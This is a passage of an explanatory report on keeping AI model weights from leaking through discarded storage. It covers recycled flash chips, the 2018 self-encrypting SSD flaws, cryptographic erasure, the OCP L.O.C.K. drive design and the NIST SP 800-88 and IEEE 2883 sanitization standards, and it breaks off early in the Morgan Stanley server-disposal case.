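Flash chips can outlast the drives they came in. Dealers in China sell used chips, and some manufacturers build them into new products. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Lost Data*, examined 614 USB sticks sold as new in the low-cost Chinese market and recovered data from earlier use on 75 of them (12%). They chose cheap and promotional sticks because they expected these to be the most likely to contain recycled chips, so the 12% doesn't apply to USB sticks in general. They found no outward feature that predicted which sticks held old data.

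A larger study by Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025), *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, reports finding old data on 76 of 1,211 low-cost sticks, or 6%. If the 1,211 include the original 614, as the similar counts suggest, only one of the 597 additional sticks held old data. In that case, the problem may be concentrated in certain batches or suppliers. The researchers found no sign of recycled chips in 435 more expensive sticks.

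These studies show that chips with readable data pass through the second-hand market, but they don't show that any came from data centers. A chip from a large SSD would also hold only part of a model. If a 7.68 TB drive spread its data evenly over 16 chips, each would hold about 63 GB of the 1 TB model, in scattered pieces. Whoever bought the finished stick would get a random chip and would have to recognize what was on it.

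However, a small file such as a key could fit on one chip, and a dealer who buys scrapped drives in bulk might have all 16. An owner who sends dead drives to a recycler therefore needs to make sure the recycler destroys the flash chips themselves. Breaking the connector or drilling through the controller may leave the chips fit for resale.

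## The 2018 break of self-encrypting drives and erasure by destroying keys

Encryption protects the data on a dead drive or a recycled flash chip only if the key isn't also stored on it. Many SSDs encrypt everything with a key they generate and store internally, so the owner can erase the data by destroying that key. But in 2018, two Dutch researchers showed that several popular drives protected their keys so badly that someone without the password could read the data.

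### The data key and the password

A self-encrypting drive contains a circuit that encrypts data on the way to the flash chips and decrypts it on the way back. The circuit uses a random *data key*, which the drive never sends to the computer. It works at the drive's full speed, so the drive encrypts everything from the start, even if the owner never sets a password.

Without a password, this encryption doesn't stop anyone from reading the drive, because the drive can recover the data key on its own and decrypts its contents for any computer it is plugged into. When the owner sets a password, the drive should calculate a second key from it, encrypt the data key with this second key and delete the unprotected copy. The drive can then recover the data key only when someone enters the password. Changing the password is quick because the drive re-encrypts only the data key, not the files.

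*Cryptographic erasure* means making encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys per second would need about 2 × 10⁴⁸ years on average to find the key. Destroying every copy of this 32-byte key therefore makes all 7.68 TB on a drive unreadable, including old copies of data in the hidden space that ordinary overwriting can miss.

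### Nine drives and their faults

Meijer and van Gastel (2019), in *Self-Encrypting Deception*, reverse-engineered the firmware of self-encrypting SSDs to learn how the drives use a password to obtain the data key. They assumed an attacker who has a switched-off drive but not its password, as a thief at a repair depot might. They warned most of the manufacturers in early 2018 and published their findings that November.

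| Drive | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Compromised | The data key doesn't depend on the password |
| Crucial MX300 | Compromised | A blank password unlocks a stored copy of the main secret |
| SanDisk X600 | Probably compromised | In most configurations, a similar copy needs no password |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the settings | In one password mode, the data key doesn't depend on the password |
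| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe | It has the same weak mode, but few owners are likely to use it |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | Compromised | The data key doesn't depend on the password |

Five of the nine models were compromised and only one was probably safe. The simplest fault was in the MX100. This drive computed a hash of the password (a kind of fingerprint), compared it with a stored hash and unlocked if the two matched. It did not use the password to decrypt the data key. Meijer and van Gastel connected a debugging device to the drive's circuit board and changed the comparison to always succeed, so the drive accepted any password.

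The MX300 was harder to attack. Its manufacturer had disabled the debugging connection, and the drive did use the password to protect a secret that unlocked all its data keys. But while BitLocker, the disk encryption in Microsoft Windows, was setting up the drive, the firmware also stored this secret in 18 other password slots, whose password was 32 zero bytes. The researchers rewrote the contents of a small chip on the circuit board so the drive would run their code, and used one of these slots to recover the secret.

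Another fault came from wear leveling, which spreads writes across the flash chips. When the owner of an 840 EVO set a password, the drive wrote a new record containing the protected data key. About one time in 20, it wrote the new record to a different place and left the old one, with the unprotected key, on the flash. Meijer and van Gastel recovered such a record and used it to unlock a drive. They considered the attack mostly theoretical, because about a week of office use would overwrite the old record.

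A drive about to leave a data center may not get that week of use. If its owner replaces the data key and unplugs the drive immediately, the old key could still be on the flash, next to the data it decrypts. At the measured rate, this would happen to about 50 of every 1,000 drives. The researchers didn't test this case. Samsung told them that the 850 EVO and later models always write the record to the same place.

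Meijer and van Gastel considered whether erasing a drive gave it a new and sufficiently random data key, and reported no failures. Most of the faults therefore threaten drives that leave locked but not erased, as dead drives often do.

The researchers wrote that their findings affect roughly 60% of the market, but that figure was the combined market share of the three manufacturers, not the share of drives with faults. They also chose which models to test, and these were consumer and office drives rather than data-center ones. Seagate told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, that its enterprise self-encrypting drives have certified protections against these attacks, but the researchers didn't test that claim.

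The researchers blamed much of the trouble on Opal, the main standard for self-encrypting drives. Opal requires drives to support several passwords and several separately locked areas, but doesn't explain how to connect the passwords to the keys. Its compliance tests check only how a drive responds to commands, so they can't distinguish an MX100 that merely compares passwords from a drive that needs the password to decrypt its data.

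### BitLocker and the drives it trusted

BitLocker users were exposed even if they had never chosen hardware encryption. When a drive advertised support for it, BitLocker by default used the drive's encryption instead of its own. An owner could turn on BitLocker, see that the disk was encrypted, and be protected only by the drive's faulty firmware.

A US government alert, CISA's *Self-Encrypting Solid-State Drive Vulnerabilities* (2018), referred users to the manufacturers for patches. According to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives and Samsung updated the T3 and T5. For its EVO drives, Samsung recommended software encryption instead.

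At first, Microsoft left the default unchanged. Microsoft's *Guidance for configuring BitLocker to enforce software encryption* (2018) told administrators to set a policy that forces BitLocker to do the encryption itself. Windows checks this policy only when someone turns BitLocker on, so administrators also had to decrypt each affected drive and encrypt it again. HEXUS reports that a later Windows 10 update made software encryption the default.

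Re-encrypting a drive may leave old pages in its hidden space, protected only by the faulty hardware encryption. That space can be large enough to hold a whole model. The old pages should disappear as the drive continues to write, but they will probably remain if the drive fails the day after re-encryption.

AI servers mostly run Linux, so few depend on BitLocker. Their operators can still make the same mistake if their software leaves encryption to the drive and reports only that encryption is on.

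### Four conditions and a dead drive

Destroying a key erases a drive only if the owner has met four conditions, some of them long before the drive leaves. A drive that suddenly stops responding is a good test of each condition, because the owner can't fix anything after it fails.

Encryption has to be on before the first write. According to a summary of the 2025 revision of NIST's sanitization guidelines by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, cryptographic erasure works only if all sensitive data on the drive was encrypted, and any unencrypted data needs another method. A self-encrypting drive meets this condition automatically. Software encryption meets it only if someone turns it on, which the bank Morgan Stanley failed to do on some of the equipment it later retired. Once a drive has died, its owner can't go back and encrypt the data already on it.

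The key must also be random and strong. BitRaser gives a minimum of 128 bits of security strength. Even a 256-bit key is weak if the drive picks it from a small set of values, because a thief can try them all. The key's strength is also determined before the drive fails.

*The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) reports that a revised standard for the encryption method in most self-encrypting drives recommends encrypting at most 1 TiB of data with one key and sets a hard limit of 256 TiB. A 7.68 TB drive with a single key is well within the limit, but it would need seven keys to follow the recommendation, and its owner would have to destroy all seven to erase it.

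The third condition is that the owner destroys every copy of the key, including backups and *escrow* copies, which a second party keeps in case the owner loses the original. For example, if a key server's backups last 90 days, a drive isn't erased until 90 days after the owner deletes its key. NIST (2025) says its revised guidelines explain how to destroy keys and when erasure may be acceptable for keys managed outside the drive.

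If a dead drive stores its own data key unprotected, the owner can't tell it to destroy the key, and a depot that repairs the drive can read everything on it. If a password protects the data key, the owner can instead destroy every copy of the password. This works only if the drive needs the password to recover the key, which the MX100 does not.

The owner also needs proof that the erasure worked. Destroying a key is harder to verify than overwriting, because encrypted data looks random both before and after the key is gone. The owner can check that a known file has become unreadable, but this shows only that the drive has stopped using the old key, and a copy of that key may remain somewhere on the flash. Chandramouli and colleagues list what counts as "proof" of sanitization among the questions that standards writers haven't settled.

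A dead drive can't provide proof of erasure. If the only key was on a key server, the owner still has that server and can inspect its records for proof of when the key was deleted and when the last backup expired.

### Three places to keep the key

The owner's options for a dead drive depend mainly on where the key is.

| Design | How to erase a drive that has died | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
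| The drive holds the key | Physically destroy it | Anyone who repairs the drive may be able to read it |
| The server encrypts, and a key server holds the key | Delete the key and its backups | The key is in the server's memory during use |
| The drive needs an outside secret at each start | Delete the outside secret and its backups | The drive's design has to make the secret truly necessary |

In the first design, the owner has no keys to manage or lose. The design is enough if the drive works and erases itself properly, but not if the drive breaks, disappears from a cart or goes back to the vendor before anyone has erased it.

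In the second approach, the server encrypts the data before sending it to the drive. The drive never receives the key or the unencrypted data, so its own security hardly matters. Meijer and van Gastel prefer this approach because outsiders can inspect encryption software more easily than drive firmware. They add that self-encrypting drives have lost their speed advantage, since common processors now have built-in encryption instructions.

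Software encryption keeps the key in the server's memory while the server is running, so a cold-boot attack could expose it. Meijer and van Gastel argue that hardware encryption is not much safer against someone who can reach a running machine. A self-encrypting drive keeps the key in its controller's memory, and an attacker may be able to move an unlocked drive to another computer without cutting its power.

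Each drive also needs its own key. Suppose 24 drives share a key and one of them dies. The owner can't destroy the key without losing the data on the other 23, so they must either re-encrypt those drives first or keep the dead one. With separate keys, the owner can just delete the dead drive's key from the key server.

If the server and the drive both encrypt the data, a thief has to defeat both layers, and a fault in the drive's firmware exposes only data that the server has already encrypted. Existing products support this combination, whereas the third design depends on drives that can be shown to require the outside secret.

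### The L.O.C.K. design

L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) is an attempt by the Open Compute Project (OCP) to build such a drive. OCP is a group in which data center operators and manufacturers share hardware designs. A presentation at the storage conference FMS (2024) introduced the project and gave three reasons for it: manufacturers' implementations vary in quality, are tedious to audit, and are very hard to fix once the drives are in use.

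OCP (2025) explains that cloud providers destroy drives by default because they generally don't trust the drives' own cryptographic erasure, and cites Meijer and van Gastel as evidence. OCP wants its specification to give these companies enough confidence to reuse drives. The design assumes attackers as capable as a state, who may steal a drive, take it apart and run their own firmware on it.

With L.O.C.K., only a separate security block, based on an open-source design called Caliptra, can read the drive's data keys and load them into the encryption circuit. An attacker who takes over the drive's ordinary firmware, as the researchers did with the MX300, should therefore still be unable to read them.

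The security block needs several ingredients to recover a data key. In simplified form, it calculates

*S* = KDF(*E*, *D*, *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ)

where KDF is a function that turns several secrets into one key, and *S* is the result, which unlocks the data key. *E* comes from two secrets stored on the drive. *D* belongs to the owner of the data, who may protect it with a password. Each *M* is a further secret that the drive can decrypt only with an *access key* from outside. Without any one of these ingredients, the block gets the wrong *S* and can't recover the data key.

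When the drive starts, it presents a public key and a certificate that authenticates the key. The owner's key server checks the certificate, encrypts the access key so that only this drive's security block can read it, and sends it through the server that contains the drive. That server can't decrypt the access key. The drive never stores the access key permanently, and it loses its unencrypted data keys when it loses power. The security block also creates a new public key at each start, so a thief can't record the encrypted access key and use it later.

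If the drive fails, the owner deletes the access key and its backups. A repair depot may get the drive running again, but it won't have the access key needed to decrypt the data, because that key was never stored on the drive. The owner should also make sure the key server no longer answers requests from that drive, as with the GPU identity keys discussed earlier.

For working drives, L.O.C.K. adds a form of erasure that is hard to reverse. One of the two secrets behind *E* is stored in ordinary flash, where an old copy might survive. The other depends on a 256-bit number stored in fuses, tiny on-chip elements that the drive can change only once. To erase everything, the drive blows all the fuses that hold this number. It has between 4 and 16 sets of fuses and can do this once with each set. After that, the owner can keep using the drive in a permanent mode, but without this kind of erasure.

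The security block can then sign a statement about the state of these secrets. The statement includes a number chosen by the owner, so the drive can't reuse an old statement. This is much better evidence than an ordinary success message, but the block relies on the drive's firmware to report the state of the secret in flash.

A drive must be working to blow its fuses, so this feature doesn't help with a dead one. The access keys do help, but L.O.C.K. makes them optional so that drives remain compatible with older systems. An operator who uses neither access keys nor any other outside secret still can't erase a L.O.C.K. drive that has died.

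### Status and adopters

OCP dates version 1.0 of the specification to September 2025 and says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products. Microsoft, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm are the listed contributors, and the acknowledgments also name engineers from Google and Micron. Support from several large drive manufacturers makes the design more likely to reach ordinary data-center drives.

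Microsoft describes L.O.C.K. as implemented in Caliptra 2.1, but according to a notice in the specification, the firmware for the security block doesn't exist yet and details of its interface may change. The notice may be older than Microsoft's description. In *OCP L.O.C.K* (2025), a talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference that October, a Google engineer still described progress toward a 1.0 release.

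A commitment from two cloud companies is also not evidence that a finished drive works, because each manufacturer still designs its own encryption circuit and connects it to the security block, and mistakes there could undo the protection. OCP expects products to undergo an outside review of this work. An AI developer choosing drives should ask for the review results for the exact drive model and check that its own key server can supply the access keys.

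### Erased keys or shredded drives

The case for erasing data by destroying its key is strongest when the key was never stored on the drive. The owner can then erase a drive that is dead, lost or already at the depot, and the people who pack, ship and test it cannot read its data. The vendor can still study the fault, and someone else can use the repaired drive. Chandramouli and colleagues call physical destruction the most certain method but also an expensive and wasteful one, and say many organizations are becoming less willing to accept it.

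The argument for also shredding drives is that their encryption can have faults that nobody discovers for years. The MX100 came out in 2014, and its owners learned of the problem in late 2018. A company that had returned locked MX100s before then could not get them back to install the new firmware. A thief who had kept those drives, or complete copies of their chips, could use a flaw the company did not know about when it returned them. Shredding a drive prevents this, unless someone copied it first.

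Shredding can also fail if a drive goes missing on the way to the shredder or someone swaps it for a dead one. As an invented example, suppose encryption fails on 1% of drives and 1% escape shredding. If the failures are independent, only one drive in 10,000 both escapes shredding and is readable. An insider with access to both the key server and the drives would make the failures less independent. But the two methods mostly fail for different reasons, so using both helps much more than repeating one.

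Doing both costs little for dead drives. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 115 unresponsive drives a year by the earlier estimate, and these have little resale value, though the operator may need a drive-retention contract. Working drives are a harder choice because there are far more of them and they are worth money. An operator could reuse or sell those that held only ordinary data and shred those that held the weights of its most capable models. It would need a record of which drives held those weights, even as a temporary cached copy.

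## The sanitization standards NIST SP 800-88 and IEEE 2883

Most organizations that have to choose between erasing a drive and destroying it use NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-88, a set of guidelines on sanitizing storage media, and IEEE 2883, a technical standard from the engineering association IEEE. Repair and disposal companies often promise to follow one or both. The documents work well for drives but offer little help with a failed GPU.

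### From device instructions to a sanitization program

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Scholl and colleagues, 2006), the first version of SP 800-88, defined sanitization as removing data with "reasonable assurance" that nobody could easily retrieve it. *NIST Special Publication 800-88, Revision 1* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015), released in December 2014, defines it as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Under this definition, owners have to decide whom they are defending against, because an erasure that stops a buyer on an auction site may not stop an intelligence service. NIST's glossary also lists a stricter definition, under which recovery has to be impossible, so a contract should state which definition it uses.

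Revision 1 of SP 800-88 had tables of instructions for each type of device. Revision 2, published on September 26, 2025, dropped them. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), its announcement of the final text, NIST says the focus is now on running an organization-wide sanitization program. Such a program sets a minimum method for each level of sensitivity, assigns responsibilities and determines which records to keep. For techniques, the organization should follow IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA) or another standard it has approved. NIST kept its own detailed guidance only for cryptographic erasure.

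The change makes SP 800-88 less likely to go out of date, but an operator now needs a second document to learn which command to send to a drive. NIST's guidelines are free, but retailers charge for IEEE 2883.

The July 2025 draft of Revision 2 explains much of the reasoning, but NIST withdrew it when the final version appeared, and the two differ in places. The draft, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), called degaussing a potential destruction technique. In the final text, degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique", according to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*. Connolly writes for Blancco, which sells erasure software.

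### Clear, purge and destroy

SP 800-88 has three sanitization methods. The table follows the draft's definitions, which match Connolly's account of the final text.

| Method | What the owner does | Recovery it should prevent | Medium afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Replaces data in every location a user can address, or resets the device | Simple attempts through the ordinary interface | Usable |
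| Purge | Removes the data by logical or physical means | Attempts with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Ruins the medium itself | Attempts with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Can't store data |

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a party such as a nation-state has state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. In RAND's attacker categories, clear protects against an opportunist who plugs in a used drive, while purge and destroy should also protect against a state intelligence service.

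Clear is a poor choice for an SSD that held weights, because it doesn't reach the hidden space. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against the old military practice of overwriting a disk many times, since the extra passes add very little protection. An owner who wants more assurance should purge or destroy the medium.

Breaking a drive doesn't necessarily destroy it in this sense. The draft warns that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read.

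A developer that rents its servers usually can't reach the drives. According to the draft, cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage. The draft recommends that customers understand their options before they upload anything sensitive.

### Sensitivity, reuse and control

The owner chooses a method by first considering how sensitive the data is. US agencies rate sensitivity as low, moderate or high, according to whether disclosure would do limited, serious or severe harm. The owner then decides whether anyone will use the medium again. If nobody will, destroying it may be the simplest and cheapest option. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether the medium will leave the organization's control.

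According to Connolly, the final text recommends purge over clear whenever possible. It advises purging media that will be reused inside the organization, however sensitive their data. For media that leave the organization, purging may be enough if the data was of low or moderate sensitivity, but the text advises destroying media that held highly sensitive data.

The rating therefore determines whether a developer can sell a used drive that held weights. SP 800-88 has no category for model weights, so each developer has to rate its own. Losing a leading model would arguably count as severe harm, and a developer that agrees would have to destroy the drive. If it rated the harm as moderate instead, it could purge the drive and sell it. Under the draft, owners should consider how long the data will remain sensitive, which could justify a lower rating for an old model.

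One passage in the draft could exempt weights altogether. Under it, unclassified media don't require sanitization if they were never part of a classified system and contain no personal data or official-use information. A drive full of a private company's weights could easily fit that description. Elsewhere, Chandramouli and Hibbard allow disposal without sanitization only if disclosure would cause no financial loss and no damage to the organization's mission or assets. Weights clearly don't meet that condition. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by naming weights and keys in its own policy.

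Control is hardest to determine for repair returns. Under the draft, the owner keeps control of a medium sent out for maintenance if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of its data. The owner also keeps control during supervised maintenance at the owner's site. But a medium exchanged under warranty or for a rebate is outside the owner's control if it won't be returned.

The same failed drive could therefore need different treatment depending on whether the vendor returns it or sends a replacement. This distinction makes sense in a contract but offers little protection against theft, because a dishonest tester can copy a drive just as easily when it is due to be returned. A developer worried about theft should apply the stricter rule in both cases.

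### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking whether a sanitization technique finished successfully. For an erase command, staff check its completion status, any errors and the drive's health. After physical destruction, they inspect the remains. *Validation* means deciding whether the technique removed the data, which also requires reviewing the choice of method, the tools and the people who did the work.

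Chandramouli and Hibbard illustrate the difference between verification and validation with a degaussed SSD. The degausser may run perfectly, so the operation passes verification. Validation should still reject it, because a magnetic field is unlikely to erase flash. Another example is a shredder that works normally but produces pieces 50% larger than the organization allows. After a rejection, staff have to try a different technique or a stronger method.

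Under the draft, nobody has to read back any of the drive's contents unless the organization requires it. IEEE 2883 emphasizes reading the drive back more. It defines both full verification and verification by sampling (Suhler, 2023, *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*). Suhler, an engineer at the drive manufacturer Kioxia, also recommends reading some or all of a working drive to confirm that a known pattern is gone.

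Reading a single block would have exposed the drive that falsely reported success in the 2011 tests. Sampling more blocks can also find much smaller failures. If 1% of the readable blocks still contain old data, a random sample of 500 has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. A fast SSD can read that many in less than a second, but the sample misses the hidden space.

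The owner should then complete a certificate for each medium. The draft's list of details to record includes the manufacturer, model and serial number, the sanitization method and technique, the tool and its version, the verification method, the name and signature of the person responsible, and the destination, if known.

An operator can't tell from certificates alone that a drive never reached the erasure station. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore recommend logging storage media when they enter service, when they leave their last place of use and when they arrive for sanitization. If 1,000 drives left their servers and the operator has 990 certificates, it can look for the other ten by serial number.

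### What IEEE 2883 requires

IEEE published IEEE 2883 in August 2022 (IEEE, 2022). According to Suhler, it was developed because some earlier standards contained no mandatory requirements, which made claims of compliance meaningless. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a buyer can hold a supplier to, while "should" marks a recommendation.

IEEE 2883 uses the methods clear, purge and *destruct*, its name for destroy. Hatfield (2022) explains in *IEEE 2883 Standard* that the standard specifies techniques for each type of medium and each interface, the set of commands a computer uses to communicate with a drive. Suhler lists the matching commands: *Sanitize* for NVMe drives, a similar command for SCSI drives and several for ATA drives. The accepted techniques for clear and purge are overwriting, block erase and cryptographic erasure.

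A speaker quoted by Horizon Technology says the people who wrote the sanitize commands for the main drive interfaces also wrote IEEE 2883. This should keep the standard consistent with what drives can do, but it also means the standard isn't an independent check on those commands.

IEEE 2883 accepts only disintegrating, incinerating and melting as ways to destroy a storage medium. Shredding and pulverizing were once approved but no longer qualify. According to SNIA, even a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can contain large amounts of recoverable data. At one terabit per square inch, a typical density for recent disks, such a square would hold about 0.8 GB. This is less than 0.1% of a 1 TB model, but it is enough for millions of keys. A thief would need a laboratory to read the fragment and would have to be lucky enough to get one that held something useful.

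SNIA's reason applies less directly to SSDs. Cutting a flash chip breaks the wiring that connects its cells, so a fragment would probably be much harder to read than a piece of platter. The greater danger is that a shredder built for hard disks may cut pieces larger than a flash chip and leave some chips whole.

SP 800-88 is slightly more lenient. Connolly reports that the final text still lists shredding and pulverizing as destruction techniques but advises against them for anything above the lowest security categories. NSA specifications, which NIST also accepts, set maximum particle sizes. A disposal company that shreds drives could therefore meet one accepted standard while violating another.

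Hatfield also criticizes shredding because it prevents reuse of the drives and recovery of materials such as rare-earth magnets. Purging avoids that waste, but owners will choose it only if they trust the erase commands. In 2024, Suhler reported that the IEEE group was exploring a certification program for sanitization. Independent tests of each drive model would fill the biggest gap in the standard, because a requirement to erase all data doesn't show that a given drive does so.

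### The related standards

Several other standards refer to IEEE 2883 or cover neighboring ground.

| Document | Published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-88 Revision 2 | September 2025 | Guidance on running a program and choosing a method |
| IEEE 2883-2022 | August 2022 | Requirements for methods and techniques |
| IEEE 2883.1-2025 | June 2025 | Advice on choosing among the IEEE 2883 methods |
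| ISO/IEC 27040:2024 | January 2024 | Requirements and guidance for storage security in general |

IEEE (2025) describes IEEE 2883.1 as recommendations for sanitizing media before reuse, resale or disposal. It overlaps with SP 800-88, but IEEE wrote it to accompany IEEE 2883.

ISO/IEC 27040 matters mainly because of audits. Many companies pay auditors to certify their security management under ISO/IEC 27001. Chandramouli and colleagues explain that this standard relies on a list of controls in ISO/IEC 27002, which refers readers to ISO/IEC 27040 for storage. They report that auditors now check storage explicitly. An AI developer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may therefore be asked about discarded drives even if it has never adopted SP 800-88.

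These standards are still changing. Chandramouli and colleagues list a revision of IEEE 2883 and two new standards in development, IEEE 2883.2 for cloud and virtual storage and IEEE 3406 for purge and destruct techniques. They also list unresolved questions, including how clear differs from purge and whether purge should still require resistance to advanced laboratory techniques. If that requirement were dropped or weakened, a drive could count as purged even though a state laboratory might still recover its data.

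### Who has to follow them

NIST wrote SP 800-88 for US federal agencies under a 2014 information security law. It doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve. Private companies can use it voluntarily, so owning valuable weights doesn't by itself require an AI developer to follow it.

For agencies, the duty to sanitize comes from SP 800-53, which also contains the maintenance controls MA-2 and MA-5. Its control MP-6 requires an organization to sanitize media before disposal, reuse or release from its control, using a method strong enough for the sensitivity of the information. MP-6 therefore applies to resale and scrapping as well as repair returns. As with MA-2, each organization chooses what the control covers, and a list that names only drives would omit GPU boards.

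Chandramouli and Hibbard quote SP 800-53 as also requiring organizations to track, document and verify sanitization, and to test their equipment periodically. In the current catalogue, these duties are additions to MP-6 that apply by default only to systems with the highest rating. A further optional addition requires two qualified people to carry out a sanitization together. This helps against theft because a recruited technician could not fake an erasure alone.

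NIST is also revising its guidance on storage systems. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2026 draft of SP 800-209 Revision 1 lists "Physical Theft or Inappropriate Disposal of Storage Media" as a threat, alongside malware, unpatched flaws and compromised platforms. It includes sanitization in routine data management, along with classification and retention. The comment period ended on September 8, 2026, so the wording may still change. Like SP 800-88, the guidance is voluntary for private companies.

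Private companies mostly adopt these standards through contracts and product specifications. Cloud providers that sell to US agencies through the FedRAMP program must meet controls from SP 800-53, including MP-6. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data-center SSDs refer to IEEE 2883 for purge. A developer that orders drives built to the Open Compute Project's specification can therefore demand that the manufacturer prove they support purge.

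Companies that handle returned goods also have a commercial interest in these standards. RLA (2023), a trade association for such companies, told its members that IEEE 2883 gives them more ways to sanitize a wider range of newer devices. But UTHSC's *Data and Media Sanitization*, a university's guidance for its staff, is still based on the older Revision 1 of NIST SP 800-88.

A promise to sanitize drives "to NIST 800-88" is therefore too vague for a contract. A disposal company could use the clear method on an SSD, leave data in its hidden space and still claim to have followed the document. A better contract would name the revision, the method and the technique, state what happens when an erasure fails, and require a certificate for every serial number. Connolly mentions that Blancco's erasure software is certified for both standards, but that certification doesn't prove that every drive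 model carries out the software's commands correctly.

### A working NVMe drive

Suppose a developer rates the weights of its best model as highly sensitive and removes a working 7.68 TB NVMe drive from a server that cached them.

Before erasing a drive, the operator stops all programs from writing to it. Suhler suggests erasing the drive in its server if it will be reused there, or at a dedicated workstation if it is moving elsewhere. If the drive holds model weights, erasing it before removal is safer because nobody then has to carry or store a readable copy.

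Staff run *Sanitize* with block erase or cryptographic erasure, confirm that it finished, and read a sample of the drive. If it fails, they can try again before destroying the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard also prefer erasing an entire drive to erasing only part of it. An exception is possible if the drive encrypts different areas with different keys and can destroy one key without the others.

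If staff choose cryptographic erasure, they should ask the manufacturer how the drive handles errors. The draft's sample statement describes an imaginary drive that finds a defect where it stores a key. The drive tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked, so a copy of the key could survive an erasure that the drive reports as successful. Connolly adds that the final text warns that future computers, including quantum computers, might make cryptographic erasure insufficient for data that stays sensitive for long. With a 256-bit key this is a distant concern, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps.

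After a successful purge, the developer can put the drive in another of its own servers. It shouldn't sell the drive or return it to the vendor, because Revision 2 recommends destroying media that held highly sensitive data if the media will leave the organization's control. Purging is still worthwhile before destruction, in case the drive is lost or stolen on the way to be destroyed.

### A dead NVMe drive

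If the same drive no longer responds, destruction may be the only option, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard. Under IEEE 2883, this means disintegrating, burning or melting the drive, so an ordinary data-center shredder wouldn't be enough. If the drive is under warranty, the developer needs a drive-retention contract or has to pay for the replacement.

Deleting an encryption key stored outside the drive is a possible alternative. The draft recommended combining this with another sanitization method unless the organization was confident that it had protected the keys and destroyed every copy. Good records from the key server might be enough to permit returning a drive that held moderately sensitive data, but the advice to destroy media that leave the organization would still apply to highly sensitive weights.

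This is stricter than the technical evidence alone requires, but it protects against mistakes the owner doesn't know about, such as a forgotten backup of the key.

### A GPU board with HBM

The rules are much less clear for a failed GPU board. The draft counts RAM as an information storage medium, and HBM is a kind of RAM. But Chandramouli and Hibbard define volatile storage as storage that doesn't retain its contents after power is removed, and suggest that most organizations focus on non-volatile media. The draft doesn't mention GPUs, AI accelerators or HBM, and it sets no waiting time after shutdown, despite the results of the cold-boot experiments.

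Revision 1 had device tables with more specific instructions, which Revision 2 dropped. Under Revision 1, switching a device off, disconnecting it from power and removing any battery counted as both clearing and purging its DRAM. For flash chips soldered to motherboards and expansion cards, a factory reset counted as clearing, but purging required the owner to remove and destroy the chip or, if that was impractical, destroy the whole board.

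IEEE 2883 isn't an easy substitute. Hatfield says it includes guidance for composite devices such as printers and copiers, and a GPU board also combines several kinds of memory. But *Sanitize* is a command for drives, and HBM has no equivalent that an owner can send through a standard storage interface. Software can overwrite the HBM on a working GPU and read it back, but the owner of a dead GPU can only wait for the data to fade and has no ordinary way to confirm that it has.

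The board's small flash chips create a different problem because they keep data without power. Under the draft, owners should assume that media contain information as sensitive as the system they came from. Applied literally to a server with highly sensitive weights, this rule would require destroying every GPU board that leaves. Few operators would destroy GPUs that cost roughly $50,000 each to protect the serial numbers and settings on these chips.

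The draft allows media to leave after an operator decides that they no longer hold sensitive data, and an operator could reasonably decide this about a GPU board. It would need evidence, starting with the manufacturer's statement of volatility. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that vendors describe volatility in different ways, so the operator should check that the statement covers every memory chip on the board. For the HBM, the operator could record when it cut the power and forbid shipment for at least an hour afterward, far longer than any uncooled module kept its data in 3mdeb's tests.

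## Morgan Stanley's retired servers

The sanitization standards leave each owner to choose a disposal company and check its work. The American bank Morgan Stanley did both badly when it closed two data centers in 2016, and hard drives with readable customer data ended up for sale online. The fullest accounts are the *Consent Order* (2020) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities firms. Both orders imposed penalties, which Morgan Stanley accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

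### From the data centers to an auction site

The data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio, served the bank's wealth management business. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to empty them. The SEC does not name the company, but *Morgan Stanley pays millions more in wake of ITAD mishaps* (Paben, 2022) identifies it from court papers as Triple Crown of New York. The SEC found that the company had no experience destroying data and that Morgan Stanley knew it was only a mover. Customers who later sued the bank alleged that it had dropped IBM, its previous contractor, to save about $100,000.

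Under the 2014 contract, a specialist disposal company was to wipe the devices and resell them, with 60% to 70% of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. For a short time, the company logged the devices in a database, wiped those it resold, and issued certificates for those it destroyed. Morgan Stanley had direct access to the database, but nobody there looked at it.

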